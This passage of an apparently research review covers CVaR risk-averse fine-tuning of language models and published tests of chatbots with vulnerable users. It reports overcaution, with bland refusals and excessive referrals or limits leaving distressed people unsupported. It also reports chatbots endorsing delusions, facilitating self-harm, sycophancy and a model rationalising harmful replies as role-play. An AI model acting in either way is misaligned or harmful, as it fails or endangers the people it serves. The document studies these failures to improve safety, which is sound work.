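*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) takes a different shortcut by combining an ordinary policy with an adjustable one. This works best when the cautious action and the ordinary one are the same in most situations, which is plausible for an assistant that mainly answers questions about recipes and code. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a separate sampler to find a language model's low-reward outputs, so the developer does not have to wait for them to occur by chance.

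### Risk-averse training of language models

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied CVaR to RLHF in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (six billion), so their results are now mainly of historical interest. The models had to continue a film review in a positive tone, or continue Wikipedia comments and other text without being toxic. A classifier scored each continuation.

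They first fine-tuned the models on positive or non-toxic text. They then began RLHF with full batches and gradually cut each batch to its lowest-scoring fraction. From there they applied an ordinary RLHF update instead of subtracting the threshold, so Tamar and colleagues' convergence proof does not cover their method. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better:

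| Task and model | Original model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Other toxic prompts, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The two toxicity results are clear, since they varied little across three training runs. The film-review result for GPT-2 varied much more (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51), and the GPT-J result comes from a single run. Risk-averse training also made the GPT-2 model slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews. The score didn't measure whether the model's text made sense. After a prompt that called a film awful and its plot stupid, the model generated a continuation that called the acting fantastic and mentioned having learned so much in college.

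*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) is the most recent version of this approach. Chaudhary and colleagues' method needs a new model for each level of α, but Liu, Wu and colleagues trained one model that takes α as an input, so the operator can make it more or less cautious after training. They used the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with a small network to predict η for each prompt and α.

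They trained at five levels of α from 0.1 to 0.9, and tested at levels in between. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, which is even smaller than GPT-2, though they also tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks included film reviews and a set of prompts covering 19 categories of harm. The table gives average scores for the worst 20% and worst 80% of replies:

| Training | Harm, worst 20% | Harm, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
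|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Earlier method at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training for the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% greatly improved the worst replies. It lowered the broader average by 0.10 on reviews and did not lower it on harm. Review scores varied by about 0.25 between runs, so the drop on reviews is uncertain. The adjustable model did about as well as separate models trained for each level. An untrained model told in the prompt how cautious to be did far worse, scoring 0.98 on the worst 20% of the harm task.

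An adjustable level could help a developer with an imperfect detector of vulnerability, who could lower α whenever the detector flagged a conversation. Users should probably not control the setting, because someone in a manic episode may well turn the caution off. Liu, Wu and colleagues recommend restricting α to a tested range in high-stakes uses and logging the choices. They acknowledge that nobody has a general rule for choosing α.

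### Bad replies and badly served people

Liu, Wu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt, over the replies that the model might give to it, and then take an ordinary average over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big]$$

Here *Y* is a sampled reply and *G* is its reward minus the KL penalty. This protects against an unlucky reply to an ordinary user but gives no extra weight to a user who gets a bad reply every time.

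Suppose policy A always gives a reply worth −100 to one prompt in 1,000, and replies worth +1 to all the others. An assistant that reliably confirms one man's delusion is an example. For any α, CVaR is −100 for that prompt and +1 for each of the others, and the average over prompts is 0.899. Policy A therefore still beats policy B, as it did on the ordinary mean.

Chaudhary and colleagues rank the replies to all the prompts in a batch together, which gives hard prompts more weight. But this ranking requires an absolute measure of harm, such as clinicians' grades, because preference scores are not comparable across prompts.

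Even with such a measure, a few heavy users could fill the tail. If α is 0.1% and the developer samples 100,000 conversations, ten people with ten terrible conversations each would take all 100 places. The developer could instead score each person over a month and calculate CVaR over people. That would also include harm that accumulates across conversations, but it requires tracking each person over time.

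### From single replies to whole conversations

Toxicity in a single reply differs from harm over a conversation. The classifiers in these experiments mostly detect insults, threats and similar language. A reply that warmly calls a man's radio code remarkable contains none of that and would get a good score. Chaudhary and colleagues used continuations of at most 48 tokens and left conversational assistants to future work.

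No one seems to have published a test of an assistant trained on the CVaR of harm over whole conversations. Two related methods do consider more than one turn:

- *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) trains on full conversation histories, but builds its reward from scores for each turn. It gives more weight to turns on which the model's safety varies between attempts.
- Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, criticise existing safety methods for ignoring the course of a conversation. They train critics that estimate where a dialogue is heading and use them to choose between possible replies. Their critics look for attackers who reveal their aims gradually, whereas a person with a growing delusion usually has no hidden aim.

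A major obstacle is that the user's next message depends on the assistant's last reply, so a fixed set of transcripts isn't enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures how often a model gives rare harmful answers to single questions. According to the paper, extending this to conversations would require a model of how users respond. Any such simulated user would have the weaknesses described earlier.

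### Risk at each turn

A developer might apply CVaR to each turn to avoid long simulations, but this produces a different policy from applying it to whole conversations. Suppose an assistant gives ten replies, each with an independent 10% chance of a slip that loses one point. In the worst 10% of conversations, it loses 2.8 points on average. Taking the worst 10% of outcomes at every turn assumes ten slips and a loss of ten points, which would happen in only one conversation in ten billion. This would make the assistant far too cautious.

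Ranking individual replies can also make training too lax. If 1% of replies lose a full point, a reply that loses 0.2 points is never among the worst 1%, but a hundred such replies in one conversation lose 20 points. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* cites counterexamples showing that choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step can miss the best policy, whether risk is measured over the whole episode or step by step.

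The best policy for a whole conversation generally depends on what has happened so far. In Ni and Lai's formulation, the assistant starts with the threshold η and subtracts each turn's reward to track how much is still needed. If η is 10 and a conversation has already earned 30 points, a reply that loses 20 still leaves the total at the threshold, so the objective doesn't discourage it. Hours of good help with a spreadsheet could therefore offset one dangerous answer. A developer can prevent this by scoring the conversation on its worst harm, or on how the person fares afterwards, instead of adding up the turns.

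### Grading errors collect in the tail

Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are severely harmful, and a grader correctly gives the lowest score to 90 of them but wrongly gives it to 1% of the rest. That makes 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of the conversations with the lowest score are severely harmful. The errors would hardly affect an average over all 100,000 conversations, but a developer who trained on the worst 1% would be training mostly on conversations the grader had misjudged.

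Ni and Lai analyse this for preference labels that an adversary has reversed. A wrong label in the tail can count up to 1/α times as much as in the ordinary mean. In their bound on the total loss during learning, the part due to reversed labels grows in proportion to 1/α, while the part due to ordinary sampling error grows in proportion to the square root of 1/α. Cutting α from 1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the first part by 100 and the second by 10.

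Their remedy gives less weight to comparisons in areas where the reward model is still uncertain. It consistently reduced losses in their experiments with four kinds of attack on the labels. But an assistant rarely sees crises, and the reward model is likely to be uncertain about them, so this remedy could reduce the influence of the conversations that matter most. It seems better to have clinicians check the tail before training on it. In the example, they would read about 1,000 conversations instead of 100,000.

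### When a bland refusal looks safest

Strict CVaR training takes no account of scores above the threshold, so it can favour an assistant that is never very harmful but also not much use. Suppose an engaged assistant scores +1 in 98% of conversations and 0 in the other 2%, where its advice is useless but harmless. A bland assistant answers every personal question with a referral and scores 0.1 throughout. The worst 1% of conversations average 0 for the engaged assistant and 0.1 for the bland one, so CVaR training at the 1% level would favour the bland one.

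Greenberg and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their simulations. A car trained with the standard CVaR method stayed too far behind the car in front, and in the server task, training with that method led to more servers than necessary.

One solution is to use CVaR as a limit and the mean as the goal, which Tamar and colleagues describe as a common use of it:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)\ge b$$

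Setting *b* to −1 at the 1% level rules out policy A, and the engaged assistant has the highest mean of the other three. A weighted sum of the mean and CVaR also ranks the engaged assistant first if CVaR has up to about 18% of the weight, and policy B first above that. A CVaR weight of 1% is enough to rank policy B above policy A. In these examples, a developer can avoid the disaster by putting only a little weight on the tail and keeping the rest on being useful.

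The grader also has to penalize refusals that do harm. A score of 0.1 may be fair for a referral that someone with mild work stress didn't need. If the assistant abandons a suicidal person mid-conversation with the same referral, the response should score far below zero and count as part of the tail.

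## How current models treat vulnerable users in tests, and what protection costs

Nobody has tested Group DRO or CVaR on people in crisis, but several teams have tested the assistants that companies already offer. Some give a model the beginning of a real conversation and score its next reply. Others have a second language model play a vulnerable user and talk with the assistant for several turns.

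A replay keeps the user's real words, including the private vocabulary of a long delusion, which is hard to invent, and every model answers the same messages. But the user cannot react to the new reply, so the test doesn't show whether a better answer would have calmed them or started an argument. In a simulation, the simulated user responds to each new reply, and researchers can change one trait of the user while keeping the rest. However, the user is only as realistic as the model playing them. Neither method shows how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because researchers pick difficult conversations on purpose, or what happens to a person afterwards.

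### Replaying the conversations of 18 users

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, built a replay test from the Stanford chat logs of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It contains 589 conversation histories from 18 users, each usually about 20 messages long. The tested model sees the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply. It then sees the original conversation up to the next message, without its own earlier reply. GPT-5.1 judges whether each reply shows one of 16 behaviours. The table gives the share of replies that did so for four of them:

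| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Facilitates self-harm | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 90.8% | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 0.0% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 7.0% | 37.4% |
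| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |

The researchers group four behaviours as delusional: endorsing a delusion, misrepresenting the chatbot's sentience, misrepresenting its abilities, and metaphysical talk. On average, 86.2% of the original replies showed the delusional behaviour under test, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. Most of the delusional behaviour in GPT-5.4's replies was metaphysical talk.

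The zero rates for facilitating self-harm are limited evidence of safety because they rest on roughly 200 replies to five people. Even if the replies were independent, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% by the 3/*n* rule. The judge, GPT-5.1, also matched human labels only 79.8% of the time (a kappa of 0.509) in earlier validation work on these 16 behaviours. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from 60%, but not 9% from 12%.

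### Why the baseline exaggerates the improvement

Most of the original conversations were with GPT-4o, yet when Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, the share of delusional replies fell from 86.2% to 50.3% without any improvement to the model. The researchers had chosen stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot showed the behaviour unusually often. Because a chatbot's replies vary by chance, such stretches will usually look better on a second attempt.

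The rerun is therefore the fairer baseline. GPT-5.4's rate is 70.6 percentage points below the rate in the original transcripts, but slightly more than half of that difference disappears when GPT-4o is rerun. Compared with the rerun, GPT-5.4's rate is 34.7 points lower (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6), which is still a large reduction.

Moore and colleagues offer a second explanation. The replay left out ChatGPT's standing instructions and its memory of earlier chats, and may have used a different version of GPT-4o. If these differences made the original replies worse, the test underestimates how often deployed chatbots behave this way. The data can't separate this from the selection effect, and both probably contribute.

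### Uneven progress and longer histories

Newer and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 about 50%, and GPT-5.4 15.6%. The rate was 11.2% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and 18.0% for the still smaller Nano. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user or claimed a special bond in 27.0% of the relevant replies, about twice the 13.6% rate of the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference. A large Qwen model's written reasoning often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play.

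GPT-5.4 was less protective when it was given more of the earlier conversation. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the standard short histories, and in 41.1% when the researchers included 350 earlier messages. Only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages could be used for the second figure, so part of the difference may reflect which users had such long conversations. In a separate analysis that adjusted for how often the original chatbot had already shown the behaviour, each additional 100 messages was still associated with about four percentage points more delusional replies and four points fewer replies discouraging harm. This suggests that short tests understate the risk to users with very long chats, who are the most likely to appear in reports of delusions.

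### Simulated users with and without a vulnerability

Simulations can test whether a user's vulnerability itself changes how a chatbot behaves. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. A judge model scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

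Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also rose during conversations, fastest for users with psychosis or mania. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims got significantly less concerning replies, so the aims alone do not explain the failures.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Because Claude models had played the users and judged the conversations, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still lower than every other chatbot's original score. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier.

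The team checked its judge more thoroughly than the other teams checked theirs. Two judge models from different companies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a summary measure of risk. The judge's correlation with doctors was weaker, at 0.49 across 488 ratings by 27 doctors, but still higher than the 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. When a psychiatrist on the research team scored a third of the conversations in full, agreement was better, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

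These scores come from conversations in which simulated users had instructions to provoke failures while staying in character. Most real patients don't try to provoke failures. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies scored 0.41 points lower on average, a modest improvement from changing a single message.

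### Suicidal crises on companion apps and general assistants

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Liao, Lim and colleagues, mostly from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested products through their public interfaces, which include the companies' own instructions and filters. They simulated six people, from a girl of 13 to a widow of 68, each at two stages, ideation (thoughts of suicide without a plan) and planning. Every product had ten 20-turn conversations with each person at each stage, making 960 conversations in all. GPT-5.4 then counted "red flags", instances of nine kinds of harmful behaviour such as validating hopeless beliefs or giving information about suicide methods.

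The first two columns of figures add up the averages that the paper gives for each kind of flag:

| Product | Red flags per conversation, ideation | Red flags per conversation, planning | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully" character | 14.8 | 19.7 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Friend" character | 10.6 | 21.1 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 12.2 | 17.8 | 92.5% |
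| Replika | 6.1 | 18.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.0 | 15.1 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5 | 3.7 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 10.0% |

The companion apps and Grok did worse when the user had a plan, which is when a bad reply is most dangerous. In one conversation, the widow said she was about to take the tablets she had saved, and Replika wished her a peaceful night. Detecting the danger wasn't enough to prevent bad replies, since Grok adequately recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but almost the same share had five or more red flags.

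The differences between the products are too large for small judging errors to explain, but the exact counts are less certain. Six experts reviewed the flag definitions but not the labels GPT-5.4 assigned, and no second model checked those labels. GPT-5.4 may also be more sensitive to explicit talk of suicide, which would raise the counts at the planning stage. The companion apps' most common red flag at that stage was "substituting professional care", at 5.8 per conversation. Only four of the six experts accepted its original definition, although the team revised its definitions after their feedback. Their disagreement also matters for judging what users lose through protection, because one clinician may think a reply replaces a therapist while another thinks it keeps someone company through the night.

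### Rankings by average and by worst case

These results show how a model can do well on average while failing the people most at risk. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, gave few sycophantic, romantic or delusional replies on DelusionEval. If every one of the 16 behaviours counts equally, with failures to discourage harm as the unwanted outcome for the two protective ones, the averages are:

| Model | Average rate of unwanted outcomes | Failure to discourage self-harm |
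|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 53% |

The small Qwen model comes second here, but it was the worst of the tested models at discouraging self-harm. A developer who chose it over Claude Opus 4.7 for its average would give worse replies to people with suicidal thoughts. Fourteen of the 16 behaviours are things a chatbot shouldn't do, so a model that says little of substance to anyone can score well. CVaR training has the same problem, since it can favour a bland assistant.

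Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were the two safest products in the crisis test. Claude had fewer red flags overall, but GPT-5.5 had fewer at the stage where users had a plan. More than two-thirds of GPT-5.5's flags at that stage were for displacing human contact, and none were for providing methods. Claude averaged 0.12 flags per conversation for providing methods, or about seven across 60 conversations. A count that weights every flag equally doesn't show this difference.

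The ranking of two Character.AI characters at the planning stage also depends on whether they are compared by their average or their worst result. "Friend" averaged more flags than "Bully" across the six simulated people, 21.1 to 19.7. But "Bully" had the worst result with any one person, averaging 33.4 flags with the widow, so "Friend" ranks higher by the maximin rule. With only ten conversations per person, that ranking could easily change if the test were repeated. The worst of many small groups will also tend to look worse than it is, for the same reason that the original transcripts in DelusionEval did. A developer who wants to rank by the worst-off group should identify that group in one set of conversations and measure it again in another.

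Weilnhammer and colleagues give a related reason to distrust a single leaderboard. They found that the Grok models behaved much like the others with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but far worse with users in a manic state. A test that included only users with obsessive-compulsive disorder would have shown little difference between the chatbots.

### Models released since August 2026

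None of these three tests includes a model released since August 2026. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests four from September (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash), but mostly on everyday conversation. Its 969 opening messages come from WildChat, and language models rewrote two-thirds of them to make problems easier to see. It checks for habits such as flattery, claiming human experiences and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human company.

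Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, the lowest rate among 26 models, and GPT-6 Astra had the second lowest. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, little better than a Claude Opus model from February. Grok 3 failed 67.3%, so xAI's Grok models went from the worst result to the best in 19 months. The opening messages had been public since May, so developers may have trained on them. However, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also had the two lowest rates on 229 longer conversations that the researchers kept private.

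Even these two models often failed to say that they were AI when a user seemed to be treating them as a person (53.1% of the relevant checks for Grok 4.7 and 58.9% for GPT-6 Astra). This could matter a good deal to someone who believes a chatbot is conscious, but it doesn't show how either model would treat a person in crisis. Earlier Grok models did badly in all three tests of vulnerable users, and finding out whether Grok 4.7 has improved there too would require running it on the same tests.

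### Refusals and referrals in a crisis

An assistant can avoid most red flags by refusing to continue or by sending the user elsewhere, but either response may leave a person without support when they most need it. Researchers have measured how often assistants refuse or redirect users much better than they have measured how this affects people.

On DelusionEval, a classifier labelled 5.4% of all replies as refusals and another 6.5% as disclaimers. Refusals made up 13.6% of replies in the histories chosen because the original chatbot had validated feelings about self-harm. Some of these refusals may have been right, and the classifier didn't judge whether they were kind or offered other help.

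Chu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions over four weeks. When the distress came from within, the chance of a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week, while the chance of a reply that pushed back, set limits or referred the person elsewhere rose by almost four points. Limits made up 55% of that increase, referrals 37% and real disagreement only 8%. The change persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often users were distressed each week. They had given the model only minimal instructions, so the results don't measure what users lose from a particular safeguard, but they show that an assistant can become more cautious without challenging anyone's beliefs.

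The same paper cites a 2026 study by Kaveladze and others, which found that replies heavy with referrals reduced people's motivation to seek help. If that also happens in a crisis, counting each referral as a success would be a mistake. Liao and colleagues score referrals as protective, with no penalty for giving too many.

Their results nevertheless suggest that assistants can refer users to crisis services and still listen to them. At the ideation stage, 82.9% of conversations with the general assistants included a crisis referral or resource, compared with 5.4% on the companion apps. The general assistants also averaged more instances of nonjudgmental listening per conversation (11.3, compared with 6.8). Interrupting a conversation doesn't guarantee help. In one Character.AI conversation, a content filter interrupted only after 18 turns of explicit suicidal planning, and the character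 then carried on as before and never mentioned a crisis service.

Needless caution with healthy users is another unmeasured drawback of protection. Weilnhammer and colleagues' healthy simulated users would be well suited to measuring it, but the published comparison covers concerning behaviour, not unnecessary referrals. A test could count both errors on the same scale, so that a model could not improve its score by treating everyone as a patient.

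### Stigma and the loss of a familiar model

For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions recruited through Reddit. The harms they found included safety mechanisms that stigmatized the people they were supposed to protect. A user who mentions a dark thought and then finds the chatbot guarded or restricted may regret being honest and hide such thoughts later, which would remove the cues that a detector depends on. The interviews make this plausible, but 20 people from companion communities can't show how common that regret is or whether users do start hiding their distress. The participants rejected both prohibition and deregulation, so they were not asking for an end to safeguards.

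Users have also protested when companies withdrew a model or feature they were attached to. Eom and colleagues describe a backlash when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and cite research reporting grief and distress both then and after Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023. OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o to consolidate its products and improve customization, so that case shows how losing a familiar model can hurt users, whatever the reason for the change. Developers should count this distress as a loss of wellbeing. Nobody seems to have measured how many users felt it, how severe it was or how long it lasted.

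The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no average difference between warm and cold chatbots, which suggests that new users may lose little with a cooler assistant. But the participants had not spent a year confiding in a warm one before losing it. For existing users, a developer could give notice and make the change gradually. A gradual change would also prolong users' exposure to the older model's risks, because on the replayed histories GPT-4o endorsed delusions in 36.7% of its replies, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5.4.
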